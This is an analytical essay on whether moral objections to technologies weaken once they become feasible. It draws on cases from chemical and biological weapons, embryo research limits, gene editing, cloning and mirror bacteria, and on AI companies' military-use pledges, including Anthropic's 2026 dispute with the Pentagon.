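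American restraint in the Pacific is stronger evidence that morality mattered. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *The Culture of National Security*, argue that deterrence alone cannot explain why countries avoided gas, because the United States did not use it against Japan even though it faced no threat of retaliation in kind. Roosevelt had promised in June 1943 that his country would never use gas first. But concern for the victims' suffering cannot explain why some people considered it illegitimate to gas Japanese soldiers in caves when American troops were burning them alive there with flame-throwers.

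A ban can hold without a consistent principle behind it if everyone can see when someone breaks it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a ban on all gas is simpler than a rule allowing some, which invites disputes about how much and where. The bombing rule invited similar disputes because cities contain factories and bombs miss their targets. The moral campaign of the 1920s may have indirectly helped prevent the use of gas by giving governments a clear line to defend and officers less reason to build their plans around it. By 1939, governments were holding back mainly out of fear and convenience.

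### Blinding lasers

Lasers designed to blind soldiers come closer to testing the erosion claim, because countries agreed to ban them just as they were becoming available. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs, and the US military was developing portable lasers that critics said could damage eyes. In October 1995 an international conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that prohibited using lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness or transferring them to anyone else. The protocol took effect in 1998.

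The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, arguing that deliberately blinding people for life is cruel beyond any military need. Some officials replied that it made little sense to ban blinding an enemy whom a soldier could lawfully kill. Campaigners answered that a soldier who survives a war can recover from many wounds but not from being blinded, and that the weapons would add to the injuries of war without replacing bullets. The objection gained support as the weapons came closer to being ready for use. The United States at first opposed a ban, then changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled one of its portable systems that autumn.

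The protocol did not require armies to give up much. They can keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable optical equipment, and the ban does not cover accidental blindness from these uses or forbid research. Governments also had a selfish reason to agree, since cheap blinding weapons in many hands would have threatened their own pilots and infantry. Moral objections probably mattered more here than with gas, because nobody was holding back out of fear of an enemy's existing stock. But the ban has not yet been tested in a long war between countries that both wanted the weapon, so its survival is weaker evidence than the restraint on gas from 1939 to 1945.

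### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The country had worked on them since the Second World War, and field trials in the 1960s had persuaded its specialists that the weapons could be effective. Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union to make the same promise. His decision is hard to reconcile with the view that no government will give up a feasible weapon while a rival might have it.

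Nixon gave moral reasons for renouncing biological weapons, saying that mankind already carried in its hands "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The internal arguments were more practical. Biological weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter anyone who used them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied the White House, argued that American research would mainly help poorer countries acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled asking whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that it would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The decision shows that a government can abandon a working weapon, but having a better weapon explains it more than conscience does.

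Even the US government did not fully obey Nixon. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that people in the CIA had kept a small stock of a toxin he had ordered destroyed.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. It provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation they set up in the early 1970s. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected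 to Britain and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Without inspections, the Soviet government was able to hide the size of this effort for more than 15 years and defend an implausible story about Sverdlovsk, and the United States was unable to prove its own good faith. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the American renunciation. A Soviet scientist who assumed that the Americans were cheating could think of the work as defence.

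But Soviet leaders had run a biological weapons programme for decades before the convention, so the lack of inspections did not give them their motive. The United States did not restart production of biological weapons, even after it publicly raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. It had renounced them for reasons that did not depend on Soviet honesty. Inspections might not have settled whether the Soviets were complying, because much of the equipment used to make biological weapons also makes vaccines. Checking promises about AI involves a similar dual-use problem. The Soviet Union was also refusing to admit foreign inspectors in those years, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty.

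The Soviet Union broke the convention from the start, and nothing suggests that the leaders who approved its programme had ever thought the weapons wrong. The case therefore doesn't show a moral objection eroding, so a public promise is poor evidence that its maker held one.

| Case | Type of objection | Feasible by | Date of change | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American submarine attacks on merchant ships | Mainly moral | 1917 | December 1941 | Pearl Harbor; the wish to cut off Japan's supplies |
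| British bombing of cities | Moral and prudential; depended on enemy restraint | 1918, on a small scale | May 1940 to February 1942 | Fall of France; bombers too inaccurate for smaller targets |
| American bombing of Japanese cities | Moral | Late 1944, on a large scale | By March 1945 | Three years of war; earlier bombing of Germany |
| Gas between Britain and Germany | Mainly prudential | 1915 | Restraint held | Fear of retaliation; poor fit with military plans |
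| Blinding lasers | Largely moral | Mid-1990s | Ban agreed in 1995 and still in force | Little military value; fear of the weapons spreading |
| American biological weapons | Mainly prudential | 1960s | Renounced in 1969 | Nuclear weapons made them unnecessary |
| Soviet biological weapons | No sign of a moral objection | Before 1972 | No change; the programme continued in secret | Distrust of the United States; no inspections |

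## Biology: limits that moved and limits that held

A government that gives up a weapon usually has an enemy to consider, so it is hard to tell whether it acted from conscience or fear. Biologists have accepted limits on their own work without an enemy to consider. One of these limits is close to a natural experiment on the erosion claim, because committees set it before anyone could reach it, and the year researchers first came near it is known.

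### A limit that nobody could reach

The 14-day rule forbids researchers to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. It followed the birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). IVF left clinics with spare embryos that scientists wanted to study, and in 1979 a US government ethics board proposed the limit. The board chose the stage at which an embryo has normally finished implanting in the womb, according to Françoise Baylis, a philosopher at Dalhousie University. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock chose the same limit because on about the 15th day the embryo develops the primitive streak, a forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, and after that it can no longer split into twins.

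Some of the Warnock committee's reasons for the 14-day limit were moral. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) describes how the members set the limit a few days before the nervous system starts to form, so that no embryo could feel pain. They also needed terms that people with incompatible views could accept. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) reports that they considered stopping at the fifth or the 11th day, and that three members refused to endorse the recommendations on embryo research. BMJ's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021) calls the limit "a clever fudge". Warnock herself accepted in 2017 that the number might have been slightly different. She wrote that "everyone can count up to 14" and that the law needed a limit nobody could dispute.

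In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to grow a human embryo in the lab past 14 days. Scientific American reported that at least a dozen countries have put the rule into law. The limit did not restrict anyone's research for the next 26 years. Warnock recalled that scientists had mostly kept embryos alive for three to five days, and never for more than nine. In *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021) argue that the compromise was therefore lopsided, because supporters of embryo research gave up almost nothing by agreeing to stop at a point they could not reach, while opponents of all such research gave up their demand for a ban.

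### From 14 days to 28 or 30

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days before ending their experiments. British law required the Cambridge team to stop by day 14. No American law required the Rockefeller team to stop, but it did, citing the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). So the first researchers who might have legally exceeded the 14-day limit chose not to. They may have been protecting their reputations as much as following their consciences, since a scientist who ignores the field's guidelines risks trouble with journals and funders.

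A call to reconsider the rule appeared alongside their results. Insoo Hyun, Amy Wilkerson and Josephine Johnston wrote in *Nature* that the rule "was never intended to be a bright line" marking when an embryo acquires moral status, according to The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a “Line in the Sand” Limiting Human Embryo Research*. They said the rule was meant to make room for research while accommodating different moral views. Wilkerson was a research administrator at Rockefeller, whose scientists had just reached the limit. Johnston, a scholar at the Hastings Center, said a review need not lead to a longer limit.

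Warnock wanted to keep the 14-day rule, at least for now. Scientists had persuaded her that even two or three more days would teach them a surprising amount, but she thought they should first make full use of the days they had just gained. Her reasons were political. Opponents of embryo research had long warned of a slippery slope, and they could now argue that the rule had survived only because nobody had the technique to break it. Extending it immediately would seem to prove them right. In a 2018 interview in the Center for Genetics and Society's *The Push to Change the 14-Day Rule*, she still hoped it would not change.

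The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, held a workshop on the question and saw no reason to hurry either. Its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, wrote that the workshop "did not identify particular reasons" to expect rapid progress from longer experiments. The Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views* records that he thought Parliament would want a much clearer scientific case.

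The ISSCR changed its position first. Its 2016 guidelines had prohibited work past 14 days on the grounds that such experiments lacked "a compelling scientific rationale", raised "substantial ethical concerns" or were illegal in many countries. In 2021 the society removed the prohibition. In *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis*, Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues (2021) explain why the working group recommended this. Most members wanted a longer limit, and all of them eventually agreed to drop the prohibition because it might hold back important research. But national bodies were to consult the public first, and a project would need broad public support, legal permission and a specialised review. Ali Brivanlou, whose laboratory had grown the Rockefeller embryos, was a member of the group.

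Johnston had asked for the review but disliked its outcome. In *ISSCR*, a letter to *Nature*, Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021) complained that the society had removed one limit without proposing another. Baylis argued separately that the public discussion should have come before the decision and could have considered a shorter limit as well as a longer one.

In November 2024 Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended allowing embryo research up to 28 days, with researchers justifying each project separately. Its chief executive explained why in a speech, *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*. Thompson said that scientific possibility "is not of course a sufficient reason to change the law", but that it does oblige the regulator to ask whether the law should change. The authority thought longer experiments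 might explain some early pregnancy problems and congenital diseases. It also argued that if embryo research is lawful, scientists should learn as much as they can from every embryo they use.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went slightly further and found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days. That would let researchers study the first stages of organ formation and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The 14-day limit is still the law, and as the HFEA acknowledges, only Parliament can change it.

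### Compromise or erosion?

The Nuffield proposal renewed the suspicion that the 14-day rule had weakened because passing the limit had become feasible. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that scientists started calling for an extension when passing 14 days began to look feasible. But she doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint, and it may have been a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept. If so, there was no moral objection to erode, and the case does not meet the first premise of the erosion claim.

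Cavaliere's history supports this doubt. In the 1980s some supporters of embryo research already wanted it to continue for as long as scientists could keep the embryos alive. They tolerated the limit without agreeing with it, so when people like them asked for more time in 2016, they were not abandoning an objection. The people who did have a moral objection seem to have kept it. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, reports overwhelming opposition among respondents to an HFEA consultation on changing the law, although people who respond to consultations are not a representative sample of the public.

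The people whose objections could have weakened are those who accepted research on early embryos but thought it wrong after 14 days. In a YouGov poll of 1,740 people in January 2017, which Cavaliere cites, 48% favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep it where it was and 10% wanted no embryo research at all. Without a comparable poll from before 2016, these figures can't show whether the new technique changed anyone's mind.

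The ISSCR's guidelines are more suggestive. One reason the society gave for its prohibition in 2016 was the lack of a scientific rationale, a technical objection that the new experiments partly answered. They did not answer the "substantial ethical concerns" it also cited, but the society lifted the prohibition anyway. Cavaliere adds that the argument from medical benefit was the same in 2016 as in the 1980s. The new element was feasibility, which she argues is no reason by itself to change the rule.

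Chan agrees with her on that point but thinks the rule should be open to change. A ban on research gives up no benefits until the research becomes possible. At that point, someone who had always weighed benefits against other people's moral feelings can reach a new answer without changing any of their values. This is a good argument for revising a rule that was adopted as a compromise, but it doesn't help someone who believed they had no right to experiment on an embryo older than 14 days.

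The benefits are also still predictions. Smajdor points out that the scientists who promise them stand to gain most directly from the change, and recalls exaggerated promises about embryonic stem cells. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, answers that the public wants research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that scientists have to study the stages at which these arise. Both could be right, since scientists can sincerely believe in the benefits of research and also stand to gain from it.

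On the evidence so far, feasibility ended the indifference of people who had never objected much, and may have weakened the objections of some who had. The legal limit has not yet moved, ten years after scientists came close to reaching it. A 30-day limit would partly repeat this test, because researchers might again be agreeing to stop at a point they could not reach. The longest cultures of monkey embryos had lasted 21 days when Clark and colleagues wrote in 2021. If researchers ask for more time as soon as they reach 30 days, the view that feasibility erodes objections will look considerably stronger.

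### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. Biologists long treated this as something they should not do. Cavaliere traces that limit to *Splicing Life*, a report by a US presidential commission, which gave the technical reason that nobody could do it safely and the moral reason that it seemed wrong to impose changes on future generations.

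Some early prohibitions were firmer than others. A 1997 European convention allowed doctors to alter a patient's genes only if they did not aim to change those of the patient's descendants. The US National Institutes of Health said in its guidelines that it would "not at present" consider proposals for heritable changes. Some official bodies were thus leaving open the possibility of later approval before anyone had a practical method.

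In 2015, Britain's Parliament allowed one exception, for women who could pass on a serious disease through their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have a little DNA of their own. The permitted treatments give the child healthy mitochondria from a donor, which a daughter can pass on to her own children. Ethicists disagree about whether this counts as altering the human germline, the DNA that one generation hands to the next. Cavaliere suggests that Britain may have been the first country to cross this internationally recognised line, and that it did so because the treatments promised a benefit and had become feasible.

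CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that appeared in 2012, made it much cheaper and easier to change DNA. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported using it on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington to discuss what limits to set. A committee of the US National Academies then studied the question for a year and published its conclusions in February 2017.

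In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke just before a second summit, in Hong Kong. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including two of CRISPR's pioneers, called for a global moratorium. An international commission reported on the science in 2020, and a third summit met in London in 2023.

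| Year | Who | Position on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Organisers of the first summit | "Irresponsible to proceed" until safety questions are settled and there is "broad societal consensus" |
| 2017 | US National Academies committee | Trials need caution, but "caution does not mean they must be prohibited" |
| 2018 | Organisers of the second summit | Too risky "at this time", but time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials |
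| 2020 | International commission | Not until scientists can edit embryos reliably, and at first only for serious diseases |
| 2021 | ISSCR | "Currently not permitted" |
| 2023 | Organisers of the third summit | "Remains unacceptable at this time" |

The most important change came between 2015 and 2017. In 2015, the first summit's organisers made broad social agreement a condition for going ahead with embryo editing. In 2017, the National Academies committee wanted continuing public involvement but did not require agreement. Its main conditions were a serious disease, no reasonable alternative for the parents and close regulatory supervision of trials. The debate had largely moved from whether anyone should edit embryos to when and how. CRISPR improved quickly over the same period, so the timing fits the claim that objections erode once a capability becomes feasible. But different committees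 wrote the two documents, so the new wording doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind.

He Jiankui cited the 2017 National Academies report in support of his experiment, although he had not met its conditions. One condition was that there be no reasonable alternatives, and parents have other ways to avoid passing on HIV. Someone who thinks the time has come can take "not yet" as encouragement, even if the people who wrote it would disagree.

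Official positions on heritable editing have moved in both directions since 2018. The organisers in Hong Kong condemned He's experiment and, in the same statement, called for a route towards proper trials. By 2023 the organisers had dropped that call and were stressing that neither the safety standards nor the governance was in place. Their position became stricter after He's experiment had shown that heritable editing could be done, though badly. The ISSCR's position became less strict. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes that in 2021 the society moved heritable editing out of its "prohibited" category, and that some critics thought the revised guidelines cleared a path for it. Clark and colleagues describe the new category as covering work that is unsafe for now or raises unresolved ethical issues.

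Saying "not yet" helps a committee agree, because people who think gene editing is wrong and people who think it is only dangerous can both sign. But the compromise favors the second group. If scientists solve the safety problems, that group's objections will have been met, while the moral objectors will have to argue their case again with a weaker text to cite.

In 2025 several American start-ups said they wanted to develop embryo editing. One of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and promised to establish whether the technique was safe before trying to use it. Another first called itself the Manhattan Project, after the wartime atomic bomb programme. In May 2025 three organisations representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their motives were practical as well as ethical, because many of their members develop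 treatments that change a patient's DNA without affecting descendants, and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

### Reproductive cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult, which suddenly made it plausible that someone could clone a person. Four months later, the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission concluded that trying to create a child this way was morally unacceptable "at this time". It relied heavily on the danger to the child, and recommended that any law against cloning expire after a few years so that Congress would have to reconsider it.

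As worded, this limit was weaker than the 14-day rule and no firmer than the first summit's statement on editing, but it has held for almost three decades. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but never provided any evidence. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning. *New global guidelines for stem cell research aim to drive discussions* explains that the ISSCR's 2021 guidelines still rule it out. Under the categories that Clark and colleagues describe, scientists may study a cloned human embryo in the laboratory after a specialised review, but gestating one is prohibited, a stricter category than "currently not permitted". The ISSCR relaxed two other limits in 2021 but kept this one, so the wording of an early statement is a poor guide to how long a limit will last.

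Cloning has become technically easier since Dolly, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. American scientists cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, though only after many failures. An attempt to clone a person would probably cause many miscarriages and might produce a sick child, so no one yet knows whether the restraint would last if the method were safe.

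Few people want cloning badly enough to press for it, which probably matters at least as much. Infertile couples have other treatments, and a clone would not cure anyone's disease. Embryo editing at least offers the prospect of healthy children to parents who carry serious conditions, and research past 14 days might help to explain miscarriage. Cloning shows that a moral objection can last as a technique moves closer if few people are tempted to use it. It is weaker evidence of what happens when patients, investors and ambitious scientists all want a technique.

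### Asilomar, 1975

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The following February, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions graded by risk. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in stages over the next several years.

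The scientists had raised their objection after the technique worked, so feasibility had made them more cautious. They then gave up most of that caution because experiments and experience suggested that the work was much less hazardous than they had feared. The change was mostly a revision rather than a rationalisation, but it was also convenient, since the biotechnology industry was growing in the same years and many of the people judging the risk wanted to get on with their research. Still, nearly half a century of widespread use has not produced the epidemics that people feared, and rationalisations usually lack that kind of evidence.

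Asilomar is less informative about objections that do not depend on risk, because the organisers limited the meeting to safety and largely left out the ethics of altering human beings and the use of the technique in weapons.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, and living things use one version of each almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist in nature, would be built from the opposite versions. For some years a few laboratories saw making one as a distant but fascinating goal, and the US National Science Foundation funded work towards it.

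In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and few natural enemies could keep it in check. The signatories included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would need large investments. They did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

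The goal was technically sweet by most standards, but some of the people who found it so argued about the consequences first and then gave it up, which is the reverse of what Oppenheimer described. Unlike the embryologists of 1984, they also had something to lose, because their research programme already had funding.

Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Participants at the meetings widely supported not making a mirror bacterium, but they found it harder to agree on which earlier steps to restrict, because some components that would bring a mirror cell closer would also be valuable for making drugs. Some chemists thought the danger too speculative to justify limits on useful work.

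Mirror bacteria were easier to object to than most capabilities. The people who made them would be in as much danger as everyone else, so they had both selfish and moral reasons not to proceed. The signatories also spoke up before any company had built its plans around the organism. Nobody has a workable way to make mirror bacteria yet, so the objection will first be tested if someone finds a much cheaper method, or one that seems safe enough to tempt the signatories.

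## Work that AI companies said they would not do

The committee that chose the 14-day limit for embryo research prohibited something no scientist could yet do. AI companies have usually promised not to do work that was already possible or nearly so. When Google declined to release a tool for identifying strangers in 2011, it had already built one, and when it renounced AI for weapons in 2018, its software was already analysing footage from military drones. A company that later breaks such a promise already knew the work was possible, but it may be reacting to an improvement, because a capability that works well is more tempting than one that barely works.

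### Google and weapons

Google supplied some of the AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, partly to help the military choose targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published principles for its work on AI.

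In the principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Peter Asaro of the New School in New York had helped write a letter from academics urging Google to stop developing military technology. In comments quoted in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*, he called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance clause was too loose, because norms differ around the world.

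Google removed the list in February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The new principles commit the company to respecting widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assessing whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles included a similar test for technologies that might cause harm, but they excluded weapons whatever the benefits. Since 2025 Google has been free to weigh a weapon's benefits against its risks, as it would for any other product.

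Google's *Responsible AI*, which announced the change, gives several reasons for it. Billions of people were using AI, which had become a general-purpose technology. Governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks that companies could follow. There was also "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which the company thought democracies should win. The last reason comes closest to answering a moral objection, since someone might think it right to arm a democracy against a dictatorship. But Google's military customer in 2018 was also a democracy, and the pledge made no exception for it, so the change was hardly a revision of the original judgement.

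Customer demand and competition explain the timing better than feasibility does. In December 2022, while the pledge was still in force, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract, according to The Next Web. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched an AI platform that ran on Gemini, Google's main AI model. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted those terms.

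Better technology may have played an indirect part. In 2018, a company that wanted to help an army choose targets generally had to build a system for that purpose. By 2025, it could sell the army the same model it sold to everyone else. The old wording hardly applied to a general-purpose model, because such a model has no "principal purpose". The potential sales were also much larger.

Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*). Management overrode them. Far more people had signed a letter in 2018, but that is poor evidence that objections weakened, because some of the earlier objectors had left and those who stayed had less reason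 to expect a letter to work.

Decision-makers also kept some of their reluctance. In February 2026 Google withdrew, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. By then, no published rule required it to withdraw. When it signed the classified deal two months later, Google said it still opposed the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

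### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That month The Intercept reported that the company had deleted the second phrase. The new policy prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and listed developing or using weapons as an example of such harm. OpenAI said it wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply". It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software.

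The first explanation has nothing to do with whether military work is wrong. The second is more substantial, because a ban on all military use covers an army hospital as well as a missile, and a company could reasonably conclude that such a ban was too broad. If OpenAI had gone no further than cybersecurity, the change would look like a revision of the ban.

OpenAI's later work came closer to combat. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for uses that included "warfighting". Shooting down an unmanned drone is arguably consistent with a rule against harming people, but "warfighting" is harder to reconcile with it.

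It isn't clear that OpenAI ever had a moral objection to military work. Its ban appeared in a list of risky activities without an argument for it, and could have been a legal precaution. OpenAI had been selling models that could write code and summarise documents, both of which armies need, for well over a year before it removed the ban, and no technical advance came in the weeks before the removal. By 2024 it also had a prospective customer with a very large budget.

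### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic had supplied its model, Claude, to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to remove its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists the undisputed facts of what happened next.

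Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use. Its policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but the company refused to drop its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave it three days to drop them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

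The two refusals rest on different kinds of objection. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable. His objection is mainly technical, with a moral motive, since he worried that unreliable weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians. If the models become reliable and the military sets up proper oversight, Anthropic could supply models for such weapons without abandoning a principle.

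Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance is mostly moral. Amodei called it "incompatible with democratic values", a criticism that would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. He explained that the matter had become urgent because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. Feasibility therefore strengthened the objection. The objection does not extend to lawful intelligence work against foreigners, which Anthropic supports.

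The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Pentagon did not try to persuade Anthropic that either use was acceptable. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but objected to a supplier having a veto, and said he had plenty of other suppliers who would not ask for one.

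On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
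|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Provisional ruling for Anthropic |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | District court, California | The designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the designation made under the other law, by two votes to one |

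The California court noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract immediately after calling Anthropic a danger, and found that the government wanted to make an example of the company. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that they probably would rehear it.

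Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic was right about surveillance or weapons. The case matters for the erosion claim because the company kept its objection when doing so was expensive. It told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. However, the objection has held for less than a year, and refusing may have helped the company attract customers and staff who share its views.

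The refusal probably did little to limit what the military can do. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. He said the agreement respected the same two limits. Google's agreement followed in April, reportedly on more permissive terms than OpenAI's (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). In the earlier example of five companies racing to build the same tool, the first to refuse achieves the least, and Anthropic seems to have been in that position.

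The California court found that, even while the military was using Claude, Anthropic could not technically enforce the two prohibitions or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A company in that position can refuse permission for a use but can't be sure of preventing it.

### Putting a name to a stranger's face

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that the company had built a tool that identifies strangers from photographs but decided not to release it because people could use it "in a very bad way". He said he knew of no other technology that Google had built and then held back.

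Schmidt's claim that the tool was feasible is credible. The same year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University photographed student volunteers and compared the pictures with Facebook profiles, using face-recognition software that anyone could obtain. They identified about a third of the students.

For years the companies best placed to offer face search did not offer it. Google used face recognition to help people sort their own photographs, but in 2018 its cloud division said it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. The journalist Kashmir Hill found that Facebook engineers had demonstrated a face recognition tool that the company did not turn into a product. In early 2017 one of them wore a smartphone strapped to his cap in a meeting, and the phone spoke the names of the colleagues he looked at.

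Clearview AI, a small start-up, built what other companies had said they would not: an app that matched a face against more than three billion photographs copied from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other websites. When Hill described the app in The New York Times in January 2020, the company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. One of its investors told her that laws have to determine what is legal but "you can't ban technology". Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop taking photographs from their sites.

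Nobody's objection had to weaken for Clearview to build its tool. Its founders do not seem to have had one, and the firms that did kept theirs. This fits Ellul's claim that somebody will eventually find whatever existing techniques make possible, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. When many companies can build something, whether it exists depends on the least reluctant of them, even if another could build it more easily. Facebook already had the photographs, whereas Clearview had to collect them without permission.

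The large firms' restraint still had an effect. Clearview sold mainly to the police, and in a 2022 legal settlement it agreed not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. PimEyes, a less well-known website, lets the public search for faces. But for most of the following years, people who wanted to identify a stranger had to seek out an obscure service instead of using a feature available on every phone.

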